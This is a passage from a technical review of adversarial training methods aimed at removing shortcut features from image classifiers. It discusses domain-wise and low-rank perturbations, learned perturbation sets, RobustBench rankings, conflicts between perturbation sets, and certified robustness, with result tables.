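Natural backgrounds rarely have such a simple form, but the photographs taken in one setting often share something, such as green grass. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this by making the adversary apply the same perturbation to every image from a domain, which is another word for an environment. Their method, domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), repeats these steps for each domain:

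1. Draw a batch of images from the domain.
2. Move the domain's single perturbation one gradient step in the direction that raises the average loss over the batch.
3. Project the perturbation back into an ℓ2 ball.
4. Add it to every image in the batch and update the network on the result.

With a small budget, ordinary adversarial training in effect penalises the average length of the input gradients, while DAT penalises the length of the average gradient in each domain. If the network responds to each cat's outline in a different place, the resulting gradients point in different directions and largely cancel when averaged. The gradients from its response to grass shared by all the images do not cancel, so DAT penalises that response more heavily.

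This selectivity requires a non-linear network. In a linear model, every gradient points along θ or directly against it, so averaging cannot remove the core feature's component while keeping the shortcut's. If the two classes are equally common, a shared shift also helps one class about as much as it hurts the other. The attack on the stacked images avoided this by using a different change for each class, turning zeros into ones and ones into zeros.

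Xin and colleagues compared DAT with other methods on coloured MNIST and three other datasets. NICO contains photographs of objects in contexts such as grass, and the context is the shortcut. PACS mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from several locations. In each, the test images come from a domain absent from the training data.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
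|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation for all images | 58.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per domain | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |

DAT helps substantially on coloured MNIST. On the natural images it gains half a point or less over ordinary training, and the NICO figures vary by more than 1.5 points between runs. IRM, which does not use perturbations, does better on both datasets with a known shortcut. The two methods are related, since Xin and colleagues prove that the usual IRM penalty is the square of a reweighted form of the DAT penalty.

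These accuracies depend on everything that changes between domains, not only on reliance on the shortcut. For a more direct test, Xin and colleagues trained on the version of ImageNet-9 whose backgrounds match the object's class and tested on the version with random backgrounds. Ordinary training reached 71.9% accuracy and DAT 72.6%. The difference is about 29 of the 4,185 test images, roughly the sampling error of either figure. They do not report accuracy on held-out images with matching backgrounds, so the gain could come from a slightly better classifier that relies on backgrounds as much as before.

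Their other evidence is a set of heatmaps that highlight the animal for the DAT network and the animal's surroundings for the ordinary network. The examples are striking, but there are too few to show how common the pattern is.

### Mixed and low-rank perturbations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, extend the idea. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who analysed ℓ∞ perturbations of two noisy features.) When they increased the size of the perturbations on NICO, performance fell sharply if each image had its own perturbation, but not if images shared one. They suggest that backgrounds and styles have a simple, repetitive structure, and that perturbations should too.

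- **MAT** learns k perturbations for each domain and applies a weighted average of them to every image in it.
- **LDAT** learns one perturbation per domain and limits its rank. For each colour channel of an N × N image, the perturbation is the product of an N × l matrix and an l × N matrix. A small l permits bands, gradients and coarse grids, but not arbitrary detail.

The table gives test accuracy. The middle column averages NICO, PACS and two other collections of natural images and drawings.

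| Training | NICO | Average of four datasets | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 72.9% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 69.7% | 72.7% | 29.1% |
| MAT | 74.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| LDAT | 74.4% | 73.3% | 52.5% |

On natural images the gains over ordinary training are again about a point or less. The gains on coloured MNIST are much larger, but Wang and colleagues chose the settings for that dataset using images from the test domain, where the colours mislead. They say that choosing settings on the training domains left only a marginal gap between methods. MAT's result also varied by about 8 points between runs. A designer who has no data in which the shortcut fails should therefore not expect gains this large.

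MAT's advantage also probably does not come from the shape of its perturbation set. A weighted average of perturbations in a ball is also in the ball, and every perturbation in the ball can be written as such an average. MAT's set is therefore the same as the one Xin and colleagues used, whatever the value of k, and the methods differ only in how they search it.

A weakened search is the likelier explanation for an experimental result that seems to confirm the value of simple structure. On coloured MNIST, MAT's accuracy fell from 65.4% with 5 to 20 perturbations to 34.9% with 200 and 23.4% with 1,000. The set of allowed perturbations did not grow, so its size cannot explain the fall. But with k equally weighted perturbations, each gradient step moves their average only 1/k as far, and the random starting points nearly cancel out. At k = 1,000 the adversary hardly changes the input, and accuracy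 is close to that of ordinary training.

LDAT restricts the perturbation set, but only when l is small. MNIST digits are 28 pixels on a side, so any l of 28 or more permits every pattern. The set is therefore the same at l = 200 and l = 1,000, yet LDAT's accuracy fell from 24.9% at the first to 10.3% at the second, which again suggests that the search for perturbations caused the drop.

Wang and colleagues also give a theorem about how much a linear classifier relies on the shortcut, measured as the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the score to the core feature's. For ordinary training, earlier work gave a lower bound on this ratio that rises as the shortcut agrees with the label more often. Wang and colleagues' lower bound for training with a shared perturbation need not rise, provided the data meet a further condition. But the actual ratio could still be high, because a lower bound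 doesn't limit how large it can get. The theorem also assumes that the shortcut has its own coordinate, so it doesn't address mixed features.

### Perturbation sets learned from examples

A designer who cannot write down how the shortcut changes may still be able to collect examples of the change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of inputs in which one is an altered version of the other. They train a generator g that takes an original x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered version. The perturbation set is then

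S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

and the adversary searches over z instead of over pixels. If g(z, x) were simply x + Ω⁻¹z, this would be the matrix-shaped set again. A neural generator can also bend, so that the permitted changes differ from image to image.

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the difference between the two images into z. Wong and Kolter prove that if the network trains well enough, the perturbation set contains a close approximation of the real altered image. Theorem 1 of Tao and colleagues requires a similar property.

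They tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with twelve kinds of corruption, including blur and fog. The radius in the last column covers three quarters of the corruptions as the generator encodes them.

| Training | Unmodified images | Corrupted images | Unfamiliar corruptions | Worst case in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| On corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
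| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |

The learned set fits these changes much better than an ℓ∞ ball, and training on it lowers accuracy on unmodified images only slightly. Choosing perturbations adversarially helps less than using the learned set. Training on random samples from that set gives almost identical accuracy on corrupted images, and adversarial training is clearly better only in the last column, where the test uses the same set as training.

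A second experiment used about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at each point of the image. Under the strongest attack, adversarial training scored 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the relit photographs. Without an attack, adversarial training scored lower, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

Neither experiment involved a shortcut, because the corruptions and lighting did not predict the label. To apply the method to a shortcut, a designer would need pairs of images in which the shortcut changes and the core feature does not, such as the same bird over water and over land. A designer with such pairs could instead train on both images with the same label. The corruption results suggest that this, or random sampling from a learned set, might provide most of the benefit of adversarial training.

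### Counterfactuals and separated representations

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) first encodes each image in a representation that aims to give every underlying feature its own dimension. It then penalises the classifier's gradient along the dimensions that seem to hold shortcuts, much as Ghitu and colleagues do for marked pixels. If the encoder succeeds, the rotated problem becomes the original one again, and a separate perturbation budget for each dimension is enough.

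The method finds those dimensions without labels for the shortcut by assuming that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the class than core features do. This is plausible when the shortcut is clean and the core feature is hard to encode. If the shortcut is the weaker predictor, the assumption is wrong and the penalty would fall on the core feature. Correlation also can't distinguish the two when both predict the label perfectly, as in the stacked images.

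*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) measures reliance on a shortcut more directly. A counterfactual here is an input altered to change a classifier's decision, and a plausible one also looks like real data. The method builds on an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on faintly perturbed images, each labelled with its perturbation's target class, but it uses plausible counterfactuals instead. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than with ordinary training, and plausible counterfactuals worked much better than ordinary perturbations.

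The comparison supports the idea that the kind of change matters when bird and background share a picture. But the labels follow the changes instead of staying fixed, so this is not adversarial training in the min-max sense. A gain in worst-group accuracy also doesn't show that training removed the shortcut.

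## What does removal cost on standard robustness benchmarks?

A model that no longer relies on a shortcut performs better on data where the shortcut fails. But researchers usually rank adversarially trained models by robust accuracy within a fixed uniform perturbation set, measured on test data from the same source as the training data. A shortcut that predicts the label in training also predicts it in this test data, so relying on it doesn't lower a model's score, and removing it may lower the score a lot.

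### How the usual benchmark works

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known benchmark, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Its operators test each model with AutoAttack and also accept stronger attacks from others, especially when AutoAttack flags that its result may be too high. The leaderboard has tracks for ℓ∞ balls, ℓ2 balls and common corruptions.

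The RobustBench track with the most models uses CIFAR-10 and lets the adversary change every pixel value by up to 8/255. In April 2026, the model ranked first was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), trained using 300 million synthetic images.

| Model | Unmodified images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
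|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse modifies a network after training. It leads under AutoAttack but drops to second place under a different attack. The leaderboard ranks models by the last column.

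Uniform adversarial training itself lowers accuracy on unmodified images, a loss the ranking doesn't show. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The 98 models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track average 87.5% accuracy on unmodified images and 53.4% under attack. On unmodified images, they average 7.6 points below their ordinary counterparts. The true loss may be larger, because many of the robust models had extra training data.

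None of these figures shows which features a model uses.

### A ranking that favours the shortcut

In the two-feature example, the shortcut has strength 1 and the core feature has strength 0.2. One linear model could use only the shortcut, and another only the core feature.

Under a uniform attack of 0.3, the shortcut model gets every answer right and the core model gets none right. When there is no attack but the shortcut points to the wrong class, the core model gets every answer right and the shortcut model gets none.

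| Model | No attack | Uniform attack, 0.1 | Uniform attack, 0.3 | Shortcut reversed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Core only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A benchmark with a budget of 0.3 would therefore rank the shortcut model first, by the largest possible margin. With a budget below 0.2, the two models would score the same. Removing the shortcut lowers the benchmark score only when the budget exceeds the core feature's strength but not the shortcut's.

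### A tint that helps under attack

Moayeri and colleagues found a similar effect when they tinted CIFAR-10 images red for half of the classes and green for the other half. They gave a minority of images the opposite tint, varying the ratio of majority to minority from 1:1, where the tint carries no information about the class, to 19:1.

They trained ResNet18 networks on these data without an adversary and attacked them on test images with the same ratio. The networks were more accurate under attack when the link between tint and class was stronger.

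The tint shows only which half of the classes an image belongs to, so the network still needs the photograph to choose among five. The tint helps more than this suggests because it separates cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks, pairs that an adversary could otherwise easily make the network confuse. To make the two tints indistinguishable, an adversary would have to change two colour channels by 0.125 each, about four times the usual budget of 8/255.

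Moayeri and colleagues got the same result when they tied brightness instead of colour to the class. To test natural backgrounds, they further trained adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9 images with backgrounds that were either random or matched to the object's class. They then attacked each network on test images of the kind it had trained on. Matching backgrounds raised accuracy in every case, and nearly always by more under attack than without an attack.

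These experiments show that a model's robust accuracy can rise because a shortcut is available. Together with the background tests, in which ℓ2-trained networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, this makes the ranking problem plausible for real images. However, each network had its own version of the test data, so the experiments don't show two models switching rank on a single benchmark.

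### Can one model pass both tests?

The two-feature example makes the choice look starker than it is, because a linear model can combine the features. To classify correctly when the shortcut is reversed, it needs

0.2θ_c > θ_s.

To withstand a uniform attack of 0.3, it needs

0.7θ_s > 0.1θ_c.

Both conditions hold if the core coefficient is between five and seven times the shortcut coefficient. The best balance is about (0.17, 0.98), which scores 100% on both tests.

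However, the margin on each test is only 0.023. If each feature had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the model would misclassify about one in eight examples on either test. The core-only model has a margin of 0.2 when the shortcut is reversed, so it would make almost no errors there.

No linear model can pass both tests once the benchmark's budget reaches one third, and no classifier of any kind can at 0.4. At 0.4, the adversary can change the input (1, 0.2) to (1, −0.2), which is identical to an unattacked example of the other class with its shortcut reversed. To pass both tests, a classifier would have to give the same input two different labels.

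### A theorem about conflicting perturbation sets

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that such conflicts also occur in noisy data. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, where η shrinks as d grows.

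Their Theorem 1 concerns two adversaries. An ℓ∞ adversary may move every feature by up to 2η, and an ℓ1 adversary may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2. The theorem states that any classifier's error rates against the two adversaries average at least 50%. A model that always gives the same answer achieves 50%.

A short argument shows why:

1. Take a positive example. The ℓ∞ adversary lowers each weak feature by 2η, so the weak features look like those of a negative example. It leaves the strong feature alone.
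2. Take a negative example. The ℓ1 adversary spends its whole budget on reversing the strong feature, which now looks like that of a positive example. It leaves the weak features alone.
3. The two altered examples have exactly the same distribution. Whatever a classifier gains on one, it loses on the other.
4. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%.

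Step 2 only reverses the strong feature, so the argument also holds for a shaped set with a budget of 2 on the strong feature and 0 on the others. If the strong feature is the shortcut, no classifier can be robust both to the shaped set that would remove it and to the uniform set that erases the weak features.

A second theorem covers image rotations and shifts. Here the adversary can move the strong feature to any of N positions, which hides it among the weak ones. The average error against this adversary and the ℓ∞ adversary is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks as N grows.

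Tramèr and Boneh point out that their data are much simpler than real data. The uniform budget of 2η is also exactly large enough to reverse the weak features. If the core features in real images are stronger than the benchmark's budget, the conflict may be less severe.

### What happens with real images

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on CIFAR-10 against one or two kinds of attack. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, half the usual one, and the ℓ1 budget was 2000/255, or about 7.8. The spatial adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. To train against two adversaries, they used whichever attack was stronger on each image. The last column shows how many images the network classified correctly under both attacks it was trained on.

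| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Rotation and shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% | – |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% | – |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | – |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | 82.5% | – |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |
| ℓ∞, and rotation and shift | 93.1% | 69.6% | – | 75.2% | 65.7% |

The network trained only on rotations and shifts is the closest parallel to one trained on a shaped set. It learned to withstand rotations and shifts but had no defence against ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations. Adding the ℓ∞ adversary to training gave it 69.6% accuracy under that attack, only 1.4 points less than the network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations alone, but lowered its accuracy against rotations and shifts by 7.3 points. The conflict between the two kinds of robustness was therefore much milder on real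 images than in the theorem's worst case.

At test time, an adversary that could split its budget between a rotation and pixel changes reduced the last network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

The results on MNIST were worse. Networks trained against a single ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 adversary withstood that adversary on 72% to 91% of test images, but the best network trained against all three withstood all of them on only 52.4%. Tramèr and Boneh trace part of the problem to how networks resist ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST. The first layer learns to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, so small changes to a black pixel don't affect the output. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary could push a single pixel past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD can't use the gradient to find this attack. The network therefore appears robust during training to attacks that it can't withstand.

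The same thing could happen with a shaped set. The network might keep relying on the shortcut in a way that a gradient-based adversary can't detect. Shuffling the shortcut would still reveal this reliance, since the shuffle doesn't use gradients.

### What a shaped set leaves undefended

The results for shaped sets in the preceding sections come from tests with shuffled or misleading shortcuts, comparisons between groups and environments, and realistic attacks. They don't include the same models' accuracy under a standard uniform attack, so any loss of accuracy there has to be estimated.

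On the stacked images, removing the shortcut would probably eliminate nearly all of a network's robust accuracy, on top of the ten points of ordinary accuracy that Tao and colleagues' networks lost. Tao and colleagues froze the photograph during training, so their networks never trained on perturbed photographs. The same is true of ordinary training, which gives 94.78% on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% at 8/255 on the leaderboard. Telling two classes apart is easier than telling ten apart, but the attack that Shah and colleagues used on the stacked images was also almost ten times as large, at 0.3. Under that attack, the networks that relied on the digit still answered at least 98% correctly.

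A designer can avoid part of this loss in robustness by giving the core feature a small budget instead of none. With a budget of 1 on each value of the digit and 8/255 on each value of the photograph, the digit would remain useless to the network, and the network would gain some robustness to changes in the photograph. It would also lose ordinary accuracy, as networks usually do under uniform training. Bunzel's comparison puts that loss at several points. The network would still score far below the digit networks at a budget of 0.3, because it could not reliably classify photographs after so large a change.

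The result also depends on how the designer combines the two requirements. In the two-feature example, an adversary with budgets of 2 on the shortcut and 0.3 on the core feature can erase both at once, so no classifier does better than chance. Tramèr and Boneh instead combine attacks by making the adversary choose between sets for each example. If one set allows changes of up to 2 to the shortcut alone and the other allows changes of up to 0.3 to each feature, the best linear model is the compromise with coefficients (0.17, 0.98), which passes both tests.

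### Budgets large enough to change the label

A large perturbation budget teaches a model to ignore a feature. Shaped sets use this to remove shortcuts, but if the feature determines the label, the model becomes excessively invariant, meaning it keeps its prediction when the correct answer has changed.

The shortcut-only model is an extreme case. Its prediction stays the same after an attack reverses the core feature, and the benchmark, which keeps the original label, counts that prediction as correct. Perfect robust accuracy can therefore indicate that a model does not use the core feature.

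Bartoldson and colleagues looked for label changes of this kind in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images. The team members then classified the originals and were about 25 points more accurate on them.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers (the network and three people) labelled it correctly, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of another class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

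Assuming people correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full benchmark would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises human accuracy to 96.46% and the network's from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human figures are rough because they come from three people who knew the project, and the attacks targeted the network rather than them.

When the attack had produced a picture of another class, the network changed its answer just as people did, so this study doesn't show that adversarially trained networks are excessively invariant. But the benchmark counted those answers as errors, and a network could score on those images only by giving the original class, which people no longer saw in them. Trying to raise the score further therefore partly pushes networks towards excessive invariance. Bartoldson and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that attacks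 during training create invalid images, which would teach the network the wrong label directly.

Shaped sets concentrate this risk on the features with large budgets. A budget of 1 on the digit is harmless in the stacked images only because the label refers to the vehicle. If someone later used the same network to read digits, it would give the same answer for every digit. The risk is greatest when a designer misjudges a feature or a mask extends too far, as the enlarged masks did in the tests by Ghitu and colleagues.

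### Certificates with separate budgets

An attack can show that a model fails somewhere in a perturbation set, but failing to find such a case proves nothing. A certificate is a proof that no change in a stated set alters the model's prediction for a given input. For a linear model with score θ·x, the proof is a single comparison:

Σ ε_i|θ_i| < |θ·x|.

This condition does not require the budgets to be equal. The table shows the limits below which a certificate holds for three models in the two-feature example, first with equal budgets and then when only one feature can be perturbed.

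| Model | Equal budgets | Shortcut alone | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |
| Core only | 0.2 | Unlimited | 0.2 |
| Compromise (0.17, 0.98) | 0.32 | 2.1 | 0.38 |

The shortcut model is five times as robust as the core model by the uniform certificate. The separate certificates show that the core model and the compromise can withstand a change of 2, which is enough to reverse the shortcut, but the shortcut model can't. The shortcut model has an unlimited certificate in the last column because it ignores the core feature, which is a defect.

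For neural networks, the interval bounds that Heo and colleagues used in training can serve the same purpose, again with a separate budget for each pixel. If a certificate covers every possible value of the pixels that hold a shortcut, no shuffle, reversal or unfamiliar content there can change the prediction for that image. This guarantee is stronger than randomised accuracy, which depends on the replacements the tester draws.

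Such proofs are hard to get for accurate networks. One verified network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, close to the 32.64% it achieves under AutoAttack. But it classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly, less than half the figure for ordinary training. A certificate limited to a small region might reduce accuracy less, since the other pixels start with no uncertainty. However, the range of pixel values in that region would have to be much wider than 8/255, and interval bounds get looser as the ranges widen.

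A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

### Is a uniform ball the right target?

Defenders of shaped sets can argue that a low score on a uniform benchmark isn't a real loss. Someone evading a malware detector can pad a file but can't change every feature by the same amount. Erdemir and colleagues found that a set based on what attackers can do protected better against realistic attacks than a uniform one. For a wildlife classifier, the main danger may be a new location rather than an adversary. Bartoldson and colleagues criticise the uniform ball even for the task where it is standard, because it includes images that no longer match their labels. They call for attacks that produce only valid images.

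The strength of this reply depends on the task. If an attacker can alter the whole image, as when people upload their own files, a network with undefended core features is unsafe whether or not it uses shortcuts. Removing the shortcut may even make the network easier to attack, since the remaining features are often more fragile.

However, researchers need a common test. If everyone chose their own perturbation set, they could pick one that suited their model, and nobody could compare the results. The leaderboard's history supports this concern. Four published defences in the CIFAR-10 track have robust accuracies of 1.35% or less. Another scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% once the evaluators added attacks transferred from a related model. According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the original publications reported in almost all cases. A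 new defence with its own perturbation set and attack would escape this scrutiny.

A common test has to be fixed and public, but it doesn't have to be uniform. RobustBench already has a track for common corruptions, which tests models on a fixed set of altered images. A track for mismatched backgrounds could do the same with existing datasets such as ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, and list each model's score beside its score under AutoAttack. However, someone would have to decide which features count as shortcuts in each dataset, whereas researchers can use a uniform ball without agreeing on that.
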